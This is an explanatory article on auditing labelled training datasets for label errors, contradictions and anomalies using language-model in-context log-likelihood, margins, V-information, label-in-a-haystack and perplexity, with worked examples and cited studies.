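# Using in-context log-likelihood to audit consistency and errors in training datasets

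## What does it mean to audit a dataset with a model's in-context predictions?

Auditing a labelled dataset means searching it for examples that would teach a model the wrong thing. Much of what a language model learns after its first round of training comes from such datasets, which may contain questions paired with approved answers, pairs of replies with the better one marked, or messages labelled safe or unsafe. People assign many of these labels and sometimes make mistakes. One way to look for the mistakes is to put some of the labelled examples into a language model's prompt, add one more example, and read off the probability the model assigns to that example's recorded label. Reviewers then check the labels with very low probabilities first.

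"Training-data auditing" can also mean finding out whether a particular model was trained on a given text, which matters for copyright and privacy. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses the term this way. Both kinds of audit use a model's token probabilities, but the kind described here uses them to test the dataset itself.

### Why labels need checking

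Estimated label error rates vary widely between datasets. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an average of 3.4% in the test sets of ten popular datasets. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the rechecked examples from two collections of English sentences paired with formal logic. Correcting these errors raised the measured accuracy of strong models by 11 to 23 percentage points, so many correct answers had been scored as wrong under the old labels.

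The harm that wrong labels do in training depends on their source. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) corrupted up to 20% of the part-of-speech labels in a set of tweets, then fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model on each version. Random corruption did little harm. When the wrong labels came from real annotators who had disagreed with the final answer, true accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy on equally noisy test data appeared to rise. Human mistakes follow features of the text, so a model can learn them as if they were part of the task.

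Repairing a large dataset can bring modest gains. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 160,800 training pairs of assistant replies, each marked with the reply a human preferred. A language model acting as judge found fault with about 15% of a random sample. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model separately on the original data and on a repaired copy, with one full run for each. The model trained on the original data ranked the preferred reply higher on 68.45% of test pairs, compared with 68.96% for the model trained on the repaired copy.

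Rereading every example to gain that half a point is impractical. One person spending a minute on each pair would need 2,680 hours to read HH-RLHF. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, doubt that an analyst could manually review even 1% of a dataset with millions of examples. An audit therefore has to identify which examples the reviewer should check first.

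### Label errors, contradictions and anomalies

A *label error* is an example whose label in the dataset differs from its true label, the one a careful expert would assign. Chong and colleagues found a film review that ends "Definitely would recommend" but is labelled "negative". Few cases are this clear. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) consider an input that belongs to one class with 99% probability and to another with 1%, and ask whether the rarer label is a mistake when it appears. They pick a threshold and call anything below it mislabelled, but concede that this may suit fairness work badly, because the under-represented cases are the ones of interest there.

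A *contradiction* is two or more given labels that cannot all be right under one labelling rule. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) gives an example from a news corpus in which annotators marked names by type. "Wimbledon" is labelled "location" in the body of a tennis report but "miscellaneous" in its headline. Either label is defensible alone, but together they give a model no consistent rule to learn.

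An *anomaly* is an example unlike the rest of the data, whether or not its label is right. One message in Welsh, correctly labelled safe, is an anomaly among ten thousand in English. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes examples that don't belong in the dataset from those that are rare but genuine. In a collection of handwritten digits, a curator may want to remove a photograph of a dog but add more digits that sit half out of the frame.

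### How demonstrations change a model's probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives the example of "The study found that", after which a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women" and 5% on "men", and spread the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. The probability of a longer string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. If a model splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe" and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the word has a probability of 0.45.

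*Log-likelihood* is the logarithm of that probability, here the natural logarithm. It turns the product into a sum: ln 0.5 + ln 0.9 = −0.80. A probability of 1 has a log-likelihood of 0, and each halving of the probability subtracts 0.69. Niu and colleagues note that a single pass of the text through the model gives the probability of every token in it, so the model does not have to generate anything. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that the permitted labels' probabilities may add up to less than one, because some probability goes to other continuations. Dividing each label's probability by their total corrects for this.

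Anything earlier in the prompt shifts these numbers. A labelled example placed in the prompt for the model to learn from is called a *demonstration*, and the resulting change in the model's predictions is called *in-context learning*. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the first full account of it, using GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Its prompts typically held as many demonstrations as would fit, between 10 and 100, and the model's weights stayed unchanged. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a longer list. The usual procedure for classification, as described in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2024), is to list some inputs with their labels, add the new input, and choose the candidate label with the highest likelihood.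 An audit uses the same prompt and records the likelihoods of the candidate labels.

This can help an auditor only if the labels in the demonstrations affect the model's predictions. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) suggested they might matter little, reporting that random labels lowered accuracy only marginally. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also measured log-likelihood. With Llama 2 70B on a sentiment task, accuracy stayed fairly flat until 60% of the demonstrations had random labels, but log-likelihood was already clearly worse at 20%, the smallest proportion tested. Accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks first, so it can stay flat even when the model becomes much less confident. Kang and colleagues found that accuracy can drop too. Mistral-7B's accuracy at detecting hate speech in tweets fell from 74.6%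 with clean demonstrations to 57.5% with half the labels flipped. Because log-likelihood responds to the labels in the prompt, wrong labels among the demonstrations will distort it.

The choice of model also matters. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) scores labels with *base models*, which are language models that have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. One reason to favour them is calibration. In a calibrated model, about nine in ten of the answers given a probability of 0.9 are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly, even with a billion parameters or fewer, and that later training can damage their calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) found the same for multiple-choice questions. An audit can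 tolerate some miscalibration because it only needs to rank the examples correctly. George and colleagues base their definition of a usable score on this requirement.

### The leave-one-out score and the margin

The *leave-one-out score* of an example is the in-context log-likelihood of its given label when the demonstrations come from the rest of the dataset:

score = log P(given label | input, demonstrations from the rest of the data)

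The demonstrations exclude the example being scored because the model could otherwise copy its label from the prompt. Wen and colleagues sum this quantity over a whole dataset, but they designed it to label unlabelled data, and their results don't test whether it finds bad labels. Chong and colleagues tested a similar score for finding errors. They fine-tuned a model on one part of a dataset and ranked another part by the negative log-probability of the given labels. Song and colleagues come closest to directly testing the in-context version. Their refined score measures how much the log-likelihood changes when each similar record is used as the only demonstration.

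The *margin* sets the given label against its strongest rival:

margin = log P(given label | input, demonstrations) − log P(best other label | input, demonstrations)

A negative margin means that the model assigns some other label a higher probability than the recorded one. Kuan and Mueller use a similar margin for image classifiers but subtract plain probabilities. They also tried scores that ignore the given label and measure only the classifier's uncertainty, but these performed poorly overall.

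Take six short messages that annotators have labelled safe or unsafe. An auditor scores each one with the other five as demonstrations. The probabilities here are invented, and five demonstrations would be very few in practice. The reviewer sees this list, most suspicious first:

| Rank | Message | Given label | Probability of given label | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What can I put in my flatmate's tea to make him ill? | safe | 0.08 | −2.53 | −2.44 |
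| 2 | Help me read my boss's private email. | unsafe | 0.87 | −0.14 | +1.90 |
| 3 | Find out where my ex-wife lives now. | safe | 0.89 | −0.12 | +2.09 |
| 4 | Which bus goes to the airport? | safe | 0.90 | −0.11 | +2.20 |
| 5 | Write a threat to push through my neighbour's door. | unsafe | 0.91 | −0.09 | +2.31 |
| 6 | How do I unblock a kitchen sink? | safe | 0.93 | −0.07 | +2.59 |

For the top message, the score is ln 0.08 = −2.53. The only other label, "unsafe", has the remaining 0.92, so the margin is ln 0.08 − ln 0.92 = −2.44. The margin and the score always rank examples in the same order when there are two labels, but the orders can differ when there are three or more. For example, if the given label has probability 0.40, the margin is positive when the other two labels have 0.30 each and negative when one of them has 0.60.

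The message about the tea is plainly mislabelled. If it were replaced with "How do I kill a child process?", a routine programming question correctly labelled safe, the model might give "safe" the same probability of 0.08, because the wording resembles the threats elsewhere in the prompt. A larger dataset might also contain twelve near-copies of one borderline question, ten labelled unsafe and two labelled safe. The two labelled safe would probably score low, although their annotators may be the ones who read the guidelines correctly. A score of −2.53 is equally consistent with an error, an anomaly or one side of a contradiction, so the auditor has to look at the example and its neighbours to find out which it is.

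More elaborate methods have the same difficulty. Seedat and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring hard examples and warn that none of them can identify which kind of hardness a dataset contains. Song and colleagues point out that with in-context scores, when a prompt has no close neighbours, the shift in likelihood reflects a mismatch of topic and is weak evidence about the label. They therefore exempted the most isolated 1.5% of prompts from deletion.

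### Precision, recall and AUC

To *flag* an example is to mark it as suspect, for review, relabelling or removal. The scores only rank the examples, so someone has to decide how far down the list to flag. Suppose an expert rereads all six messages and finds two wrong labels, one on the tea message and one on the request to find an ex-wife, which should be labelled "unsafe".

*Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are bad, and *recall* is the share of bad examples that the audit flags. Flagging only the top message gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Flagging the top two lowers precision to 1/2 and leaves recall at 1/2. Flagging the top three catches both bad labels, for a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1.

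*AUC*, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. Two bad messages and four good ones make eight pairs. The tea message ranks above all four good ones and the ex-wife message above three, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

An audit easily misses examples like the ex-wife message. Chong and colleagues compared the losses (negative log-probabilities) of different kinds of wrong label. Randomly corrupted labels had clearly different losses from correct ones, but the losses of human errors overlapped heavily with those of clean data. A method that does well on artificial errors may therefore have much lower recall on real ones.

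Precision can also be low despite a good AUC when bad labels are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 labels are bad, a cut-off that catches 900 of them but also flags a tenth of the good ones produces 9,900 false alarms, and precision is about 8%. Kuan and Mueller argue that high precision matters more than high recall for large datasets, because reviewers get little use from a list with many correctly labeled examples in it.

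## How is one label scored against the other labelled examples?

A label's leave-one-out score depends partly on factors unrelated to whether the label is correct. Long labels score lower than short ones, common words score higher than rare ones, and the same example can score differently when the demonstrations are reordered. An auditor who ignores these effects may send reviewers a list full of correctly labelled examples with uncommon labels.

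### Correcting for the label itself

Each extra token multiplies a label's probability by a number below one, so a long label starts at a disadvantage. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) saw this when Llama 3.1 8B sorted Yahoo questions by topic and chose the short labels "Health" and "Sports" far too often. Rescaling the permitted labels' probabilities to sum to one does not help, because it leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

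Averaging over tokens, by taking the *n*th root of the probability of a label with *n* tokens, is the obvious fix, but it favors labels with predictable tokens. After "Business &", the token "Finance" is nearly certain, which raises the average for the whole label. With this fix, the model chose "Business & Finance" too often.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore add a second step. They divide each label's length-adjusted probability by the probability the same label gets when the input has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. In logarithms:

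corrected score = log P(given label | input, demonstrations) − log P(given label | "N/A", demonstrations)

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) describes using two prompts with the same instructions and demonstrations, changing only the text to be classified. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to "safe" and 0.40 to "unsafe" for a message, but 0.80 and 0.20 for "N/A". Dividing the message's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.75 and 2.00, which rescale to 0.27 and 0.73, so the message had looked safe only because the prompt already favoured that label.

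Some of this bias comes from pretraining, where some label words were more frequent than others. The rest comes from the prompt. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) lists biases toward the most common label among the demonstrations and toward the labels nearest the end. The correction therefore has to be recomputed whenever the demonstrations change, and according to the same paper, doing this for every query can take a prohibitive amount of computation. An auditor can avoid most of that computation by scoring a large batch of examples against one fixed set of demonstrations drawn from outside the batch.

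*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that, with two labels, the standard corrections all compare the gap between the labels' log-probabilities with a reference point. They differ only in where that point comes from ("N/A", random words from the same domain, or the average of the batch). If the reference point is the same for every example, the correction doesn't change the order in which the examples recorded as safe appear on the reviewer's list. It moves them all up or down together relative to the examples recorded as unsafe, which determines how many flags each class receives.

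Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested their method on predicting labels, not on finding bad ones. Across eight datasets, with five random demonstrations, it beat the next-best method by 6.9 to 8.8 points of macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 37.8 to 59.5 on a set of bank queries with 77 labels. But it fell from 83.8 to 78.0 on news stories with only four labels, where the five demonstrations already included every label and the correction only hurt. Correcting without first adjusting for length did much worse, with scores near zero on several datasets.

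An auditor can often avoid the length problem by numbering the labels, so that each answer is a single token. Limited access to probabilities can be harder to work around, because some commercial interfaces return them for only the 20 most likely tokens, and a suspicious label may not be among those. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the corrections also need a fixed list of labels, so they can't be used for free-text answers.

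The best evidence that such biases distort an audit comes from trained classifiers. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George et al., 2025) compared error detectors on 19 datasets before and after calibrating the underlying classifier on held-out examples. Without calibration, the detectors removed examples of rare classes faster than others. In a set of text messages, about 90% of them legitimate, the five most suspicious examples before calibration were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the list included two advertisements for a Nokia phone that the dataset had labelled legitimate. A few dozen held-out examples were enough to bring some benefit. An in-context audit of safety data risks the same bias against rare classes, since the harmful class is often rare.

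### Choosing and ordering the demonstrations

Shuffling the demonstrations changes a model's predictions almost as much as replacing them. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew ten sets of demonstrations for each task and put every set into ten random orders. Accuracy varied with an average standard deviation of 2.25 percentage points when the set changed and 1.97 when only the order changed. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order (2.34) than to the choice of examples (1.98). These figures measure accuracy over 500 test examples, where gains on some can cancel losses on others, so a single example's score may vary much more.

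An auditor can reduce this noise by scoring each example several times, with new demonstrations in a new order each time, and averaging the results. Averaging probabilities can give a very different result from averaging log-likelihoods. If three prompts give the recorded label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the mean probability is 0.60, but the mean log-likelihood is −1.61, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.20, because the very low value dominates the sum of logarithms. That value might come from a mislabelled demonstration, in which case it should count for little, or from the only prompt that contained a relevant comparison. Keeping the individual scores lets a reviewer check which explanation is right.

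Searching for one good order is less attractive. Li and colleagues found that trying 16 to 32 orders on a labelled development set recovered over 98% of the best order's accuracy on classification tasks. But if the development set came from the dataset being audited, the search would favour the order that best reproduced that dataset's mistakes. The best order for one set of mathematics problems also did no better than average on another.

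The demonstrations can be chosen at random or for their similarity to the example being scored. A random sample shows the model the general labelling rule. Similar examples show how annotators treated the closest cases, which helps a reviewer judge a borderline message, but near-copies may all contain the same mistake. Kang and colleagues tried two ways of retrieving similar tweets for hate-speech detection with Llama 2 7B. With the first, which returned mostly non-hateful tweets, accuracy fell from 59.5% with clean labels to 52.9% when half the labels were wrong. With the second, which returned a more balanced mix, accuracy started higher but fell further, from 71.4% to 55.8%.

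A reasonable default is to choose demonstrations at random, with roughly equal numbers from each class, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense did. On Llama 3.1 8B, their corrected scores with random demonstrations beat a method that selected demonstrations by similarity, 63.5 to 53.4. The other method also let the model write freely and matched its text to the nearest label, so the result does not show which kind of demonstration is better.

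### In-context pointwise V-information

One published measure builds the correction for popular labels into its definition. *In-context pointwise V-information* is the log-probability of the label with the input shown, minus its log-probability with the input left blank:

V-information = log₂ P(given label | input, demonstrations) − log₂ P(given label | blank input, demonstrations with blank inputs)

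Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this score in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*. Their blank prompt removes the text of every demonstration and of the example being scored, leaving only a list of labels. The model can then do little more than guess from how often each label appears. The "N/A" correction is similar but keeps the demonstrations' text. The score uses base-2 logarithms, so it is measured in bits, and each bit represents a doubling of the label's probability from reading the input.

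The V stands for a family of models. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) proposed the original measure in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* and explained the idea with encryption. An encrypted film review contains as much information as the plain text, but a model can't use it to predict the reviewer's opinion. They measured usable information by fine-tuning two copies of a model, one on inputs with their labels and one on the labels alone. Lu and colleagues replaced the two training runs with two prompts.

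Three of the six messages from the earlier example illustrate the measure. The probabilities are again invented, with the blank-prompt values set to match the label frequencies among the other five messages.

| Message | Given label | Probability with input | Probability with blanks | V-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can I put in my flatmate's tea to make him ill? | safe | 0.08 | 0.60 | −2.91 |
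| Which bus goes to the airport? | safe | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.58 |
| Help me read my boss's private email. | unsafe | 0.87 | 0.20 | +2.12 |

For the tea message, log₂ 0.08 − log₂ 0.60 = −3.64 + 0.74 = −2.91, allowing for rounding. The recorded label is 7.5 times less probable given the message than it is from label frequencies alone. The other two rows swap order relative to the plain score. The email message had a slightly lower log-likelihood than the bus message, but its label, "unsafe", was improbable before the text was read, so the text added much more evidence for it.

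A value near zero means the input barely helped the model predict the label, and a negative value means the input lowered the label's predicted probability. A wrong label is one possible cause. Lu and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to score CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or unacceptable English. "John wrote books.", recorded as unacceptable, scored −11.26 bits. A garbled sentence beginning "The harder it has rained, how much faster", recorded as acceptable, scored −13.37 bits. They judged both labels to be wrong.

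The label may also be correct but hard to predict. In a collection of sentences from medical papers, one sentence says that a bacterial supplement "should be further explored" against bone loss. Its label, "no advice", scored −3.62 bits. The label is correct because the annotation guidelines count advice about health practice and exclude calls for more research. A model can't infer this rule from a few demonstrations.

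The reverse mistake is also possible. If a rare label's probability rises from 0.05 with blanks to 0.30 with the input, the label gains 2.58 bits, yet the model still puts 0.70 on other labels. An auditor who looked only for negative gains would miss this example, even though its margin could well be negative, so it makes sense to record both the gain and the margin.

Lu and colleagues tested the measure's stability on seven datasets and eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They correlated the values that the same examples received with different sets of demonstrations. The median correlation was 0.71, but the mean was 0.55, and 22.9% of the comparisons fell below 0.3. When they changed the number of demonstrations instead, the median was 0.74 and the mean 0.44. They call the estimates "quite stable", partly because different sets of demonstrations rarely produced significantly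 different averages. Stable averages aren't enough for an audit, because two prompts can produce the same average and still rank the examples differently. Because so many of the correlations were weak, a single set of demonstrations is a poor basis for listing suspect examples.

Examples on which human annotators disagree should generally get lower values, but most models under 7 billion parameters tended to give them higher ones. GPT-3 tended to give them lower values, but the correlation with annotator agreement was weak, at 0.22 on one dataset of sentence pairs and 0.17 on another. Fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller model, reached 0.23 and 0.37 on the same examples using the original measure. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the fine-tuned version of the measure for small models.

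None of this measures how many low-scoring labels are wrong. The only in-context evidence on that is a handful of sentences that the researchers read themselves, with no figures for precision or recall. There is slightly more evidence for the original measure, fine-tuned V-information. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) applied it to pairs of assistant replies and found that filtering the pairs by their V-information before training improved the resulting model.

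### Label-in-a-haystack

In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) deliberately break the leave-one-out rule. They include the example and its recorded label in the prompt as one of the demonstrations, then present the same example again at the end and have the model do the task, such as naming the emotions in a tweet. The model can easily answer by copying the label already in the prompt. If it gives a different label, they flag the example and treat the model's label as a suggested correction.

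The method uses the label that the model generates, not the label's log-likelihood, so it works with models that don't reveal their probabilities. But it gives only a yes or no for each example, so a reviewer with time to check 200 examples can't rank them to find the 200 most suspect.

Chochlakis and colleagues had no list of true errors to compare with the flags, so they set four tests that a sound method should pass:

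- *Nonconformity*: the model fails to copy some of the dataset's labels, but only a small share of them.
- *Diversity*: it copies the labels of different annotators at similarly high rates.
- *Noise rejection*: when the researchers replace the recorded label with a random one, the model rarely copies it.
- *Rectification*: after seeing a random label, the model writes something closer to the original label than to the random one.

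They ran the tests with 5, 15, 25, 55 and 75 demonstrations, on 100 examples for each of three random seeds. The data included tweets labelled with 11 emotions (SemEval), online comments labelled with 27 emotions that they pooled into seven (GoEmotions), and Reddit posts labelled with six moral concerns such as loyalty and care. On the tweets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B passed the three tests that apply to a single set of labels. On GoEmotions, only a few combinations of model and prompt length passed clearly. On the moral labels, GPT-3.5 failed two of the tests, and smaller models treated real and random labels similarly.

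Small models tended to copy whatever label they saw. The researchers attribute this to competition between the label in the prompt, which encourages copying, and pretraining, which favours the model's own reading of the text. In a small model, the influence of pretraining is weak, so the model copies even a random label. In a larger model, it is strong enough to override a label that makes no sense, but usually not one that is merely the model's second choice. Size may not be enough, however. GPT-4 did better than the newer GPT-4o mini, and the researchers suspect that developers had trained the newer model to comply more readily with what users give it.

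Six colleagues of the researchers, all men aged 20 to 28, judged some of the tweet labels without knowing what the models had done. They also chose between the original label and the model's replacement wherever the model had failed to copy the original.

| Model | Copied labels judged reasonable | Flagged labels judged unreasonable | Replacement preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 41 of 56 |
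| GPT-4o mini | 42 of 60 | 27 of 39 | 31 of 39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 38 of 60 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 26 of 38 |

GPT-4's flags have a precision of about 87% by this count, which is high for such subjective labels. Recall is probably much lower, because the judges also rejected 5 of the 30 labels that GPT-4 had copied, and copied labels make up most of the dataset. If GPT-4 flagged 100 labels in every 1,000, these rates would imply about 87 unreasonable labels among the flags and 150 among the other 900, for a recall of 37%. The samples are small, but low recall is consistent with the design, in which GPT-4 copies any label it considers acceptable. GPT-4 did not produce better labels when asked to label the tweets without seeing the recorded label. The judges preferred its answers to the originals in 28 of 60 cases.

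Retraining gave weaker support. The researchers trained a BERT-based classifier on the original labels and on several altered versions, and measured micro-F1, which pools precision and recall over all labels. Replacing the flagged labels throughout the data raised the score from 0.652 to 0.653 on GoEmotions and from 0.689 to 0.692 on the tweets. Those gains are tiny, and because the researchers had also replaced labels in the test data, the classifier was partly scored against the language model's own labels. When they replaced only the training labels, the scores fell to 0.642 and 0.680. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that the method needs to run throughout annotation. The results are equally consistent with the replacements having made the labels more uniform but no more accurate.

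### Labels on which reasonable people differ

Emotion, morality and offence often have no single true label, so an audit can do harm by treating a minority opinion as a mistake. If 60% of careful annotators would call a comment angry and 40% would call it sad, a perfectly calibrated model gives "sad" a probability of 0.40, and the label's margin is ln 0.40 − ln 0.60 = −0.41. A rule that flags every negative margin would send each "sad" label for review and leave each "angry" label alone. If reviewers deferred to the model, they would remove the disagreement from the dataset.

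Chochlakis and colleagues look for unreasonable labels instead. They call a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still follow reasoning that leads to it. Showing the model the recorded label helps with this because it raises that label's probability before the model answers. A label that would have a probability of 0.40 without being shown will probably pass, but one at 0.01 may not.

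In the diversity test, most models copied individual annotators' labels at similar and fairly high rates on GoEmotions and the moral labels, even where the annotators' choices had little in common. For one group on GoEmotions, the average overlap between annotators was as low as 0.43, where 1 means identical labels. The models rejected labels that merged several people's answers more often than they rejected any individual's. Some of the apparent errors in these datasets may therefore come from the merging.

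The researchers ran a more controlled test on a dataset of slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed. Each sentence has two harm labels, one assuming the writer belongs to the group and one assuming the writer is an outsider. The researchers used only one set of labels in the demonstrations and didn't tell the model which. The more capable models picked up the difference and accepted insiders' uses as harmless, and they improved with more demonstrations, but they still handled the outsider labels better. An audit of such data would raise more false alarms about harmless speech by the people the labels are meant to protect, and the researchers urge "immense caution" in sensitive settings.

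With 25 demonstrations, GPT-4o mini also reproduced the rarest label less accurately. Its F1 was above 0.92 for most emotion labels on the tweets but 0.87 for "trust", which had the fewest examples.

### Repairing the demonstrations first

All of these scores assume that most of the demonstrations have correct labels. Kang and colleagues tried to make that assumption safer with a method called *rectification*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to read ten demonstrations at once, some with deliberately corrupted labels, and write out a corrected list. The fine-tuning required a clean subset equal to 10% of the training data, so rectification isn't an in-context method, but an auditor could use it to clean a prompt before scoring. It raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on hateful tweets from 63.7% to 70.2%, averaged over noise levels from zero to one half.

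Applying the corrections to the dataset itself would be risky. On the tweets, with 10% of the labels corrupted, 95.1% of the rewritten labels were right, up from 90%. On film reviews with five grades from "terrible" to "great", only 67.3% were right at the same noise level. There, the rewriting replaced far more correct labels than incorrect ones, although the corrected prompts still performed better than the uncorrected ones when noise was high. Changing a review's grade from "great" to "good" adds an error to the dataset, even though a prompt containing that review can still work.

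## How are free-text answers scored when there is no fixed set of labels?

Many training datasets contain written answers instead of labels. An auditor can still compute a leave-one-out score for a written answer, because a model assigns a probability to each of its tokens. But there is no complete list of alternative answers, so the auditor can't compute a margin or rescale the probabilities to add up to one, as they could with a fixed set of labels. An auditor could write a few candidate answers and rescale over those, but *JET* (2026) points out that adding or duplicating a candidate then changes the result.

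### Why a correct answer can score badly

A language model spreads its probability over every possible wording of an answer, so a correct answer in a rare wording can score lower than a wrong answer. In an example from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), GPT-3 is asked about the most populous nation in North America. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

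Writing style can affect the likelihood of a long answer more than that of a short label. If an annotator writes tersely, in dialect or in technical language, their answers may lose a little probability at many tokens, and an audit that ranks by likelihood will send those answers to reviewers whether or not they are right. Total log-likelihood also penalises length, which is already a problem for long labels and a bigger one for free text, so long answers collect at the bottom of the ranking.

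The usual remedy is to average over the answer's *n* tokens:

average log-likelihood = (1/n) × [log P(token 1 | question, demonstrations) + … + log P(token n | question, demonstrations, earlier tokens)]

*Perplexity* is the same quantity on another scale, exp(−average log-likelihood). If a model gives every token a probability of one third, the perplexity is 3. Higher values are more suspicious.

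Suppose a dataset contains the question "What should I do if a pan of oil catches fire?" The table compares three answers the dataset might record, with invented probabilities.

| Recorded answer | Token probabilities | Total log-likelihood | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clap a lid on it | 0.01, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 | −6.14 | −1.23 | 3.41 |
| Pour water over the flames | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9, 0.7 | −4.37 | −0.87 | 2.40 |
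| A fluent 20-token version of the advice to use water | 0.7 each | −7.13 | −0.36 | 1.43 |

Water makes burning oil spread, so only the first answer is right, yet it has the worst perplexity. Three quarters of its total log-likelihood comes from the word "Clap". The long wrong answer has the lowest total log-likelihood of the three but the best average per token.

Averaging doesn't fully remove the effect of length, and can reverse it. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that later tokens in model-generated text get higher probabilities. After the twentieth token, the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens, which favours long answers. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found a visible correlation between length and averaged log-likelihood on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. Whether averaging helps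 depends on the data. When Holtzman and colleagues had the largest GPT-3 model choose between answers, averaging raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 77.2%, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on easy school science questions. An auditor can reduce the problem by ranking answers only against others of similar length.

Averaging can also hide a single wrong word. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. Replacing one token with a wrong drug dose that has a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity only to 1.15. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a wide class of language models. If such a model can copy one ever-longer string of bits with certainty, it must copy some other strings wrongly even though their perplexity approaches 1, the best possible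 value. They also tested Gemma 3 4B on a row of 0s and a row of 0s ending in a 1. As the rows got longer, the two perplexities converged, while the probability of the final 1 collapsed. In an audit, that final 1 would be a token on which the model and the dataset disagree, but it would barely change the perplexity.

### Two ways to discount the wording

One option is to measure the answer's perplexity with and without the question, then divide the first by the second. Unusual language raises both perplexities, so much of the effect of style cancels. The idea is similar to V-information, and to the correction for labels that a prompt makes likely before the input is added. *Superfiltering* (2024) uses this ratio, called *instruction-following difficulty*, to choose training data.

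A high ratio means that the question did little to make the answer predictable, which is what an auditor would expect of a mismatched answer. Data selectors read it differently. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, describe *Superfiltering* as a way to prune simple examples, which leaves the high ratios in. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 10% of a dataset that this method selected, and compared it with a copy trained on everything. A language model acting as judge preferred the first model's replies often enough that its wins exceeded its losses by about 20% of the test questions. Many high-ratio examples must therefore be useful hard cases, and an auditor who deleted them all would probably damage the dataset. (Han and Huang's own method scores an example by how much it helps the model on related ones.)

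The other option is to show the model the question with its recorded answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of "True" as the score. This reduces free text to two labels. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared this score with likelihood on about 1,700 factual questions, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if it was missing, and measured how often each score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Asking the model beat both total and averaged likelihood in all 12 combinations of model and question type.

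Asking the model about each answer is still far from reliable. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's length-normalised likelihood was 0.873 for "BMW" and 0.001 for the correct "Volvo Buses". Asking about each answer raised "Volvo Buses" to 0.980, but "BMW Group" also got 0.980. The study shows that likelihood is a weak test of truth, but because all the wrong answers came from the models themselves, it doesn't show how many annotators' mistakes this method would catch.

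### Local perplexity ranking

The answers to some questions are harder to predict than others. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, when they tried to keep wrong answers out of a prompt's demonstrations. They corrupted answers by either swapping in an output from an unrelated task or having ChatGPT write a plausible but false one. Under Llama 2 7B, the corrupted examples had higher perplexity than the clean ones, but they call the difference "marginal", and it was smaller for the plausible answers.

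This may be partly because they computed perplexity over the question and answer together. When a science question has a supporting passage and a one-word answer, the answer contributes only a token or two to the average.

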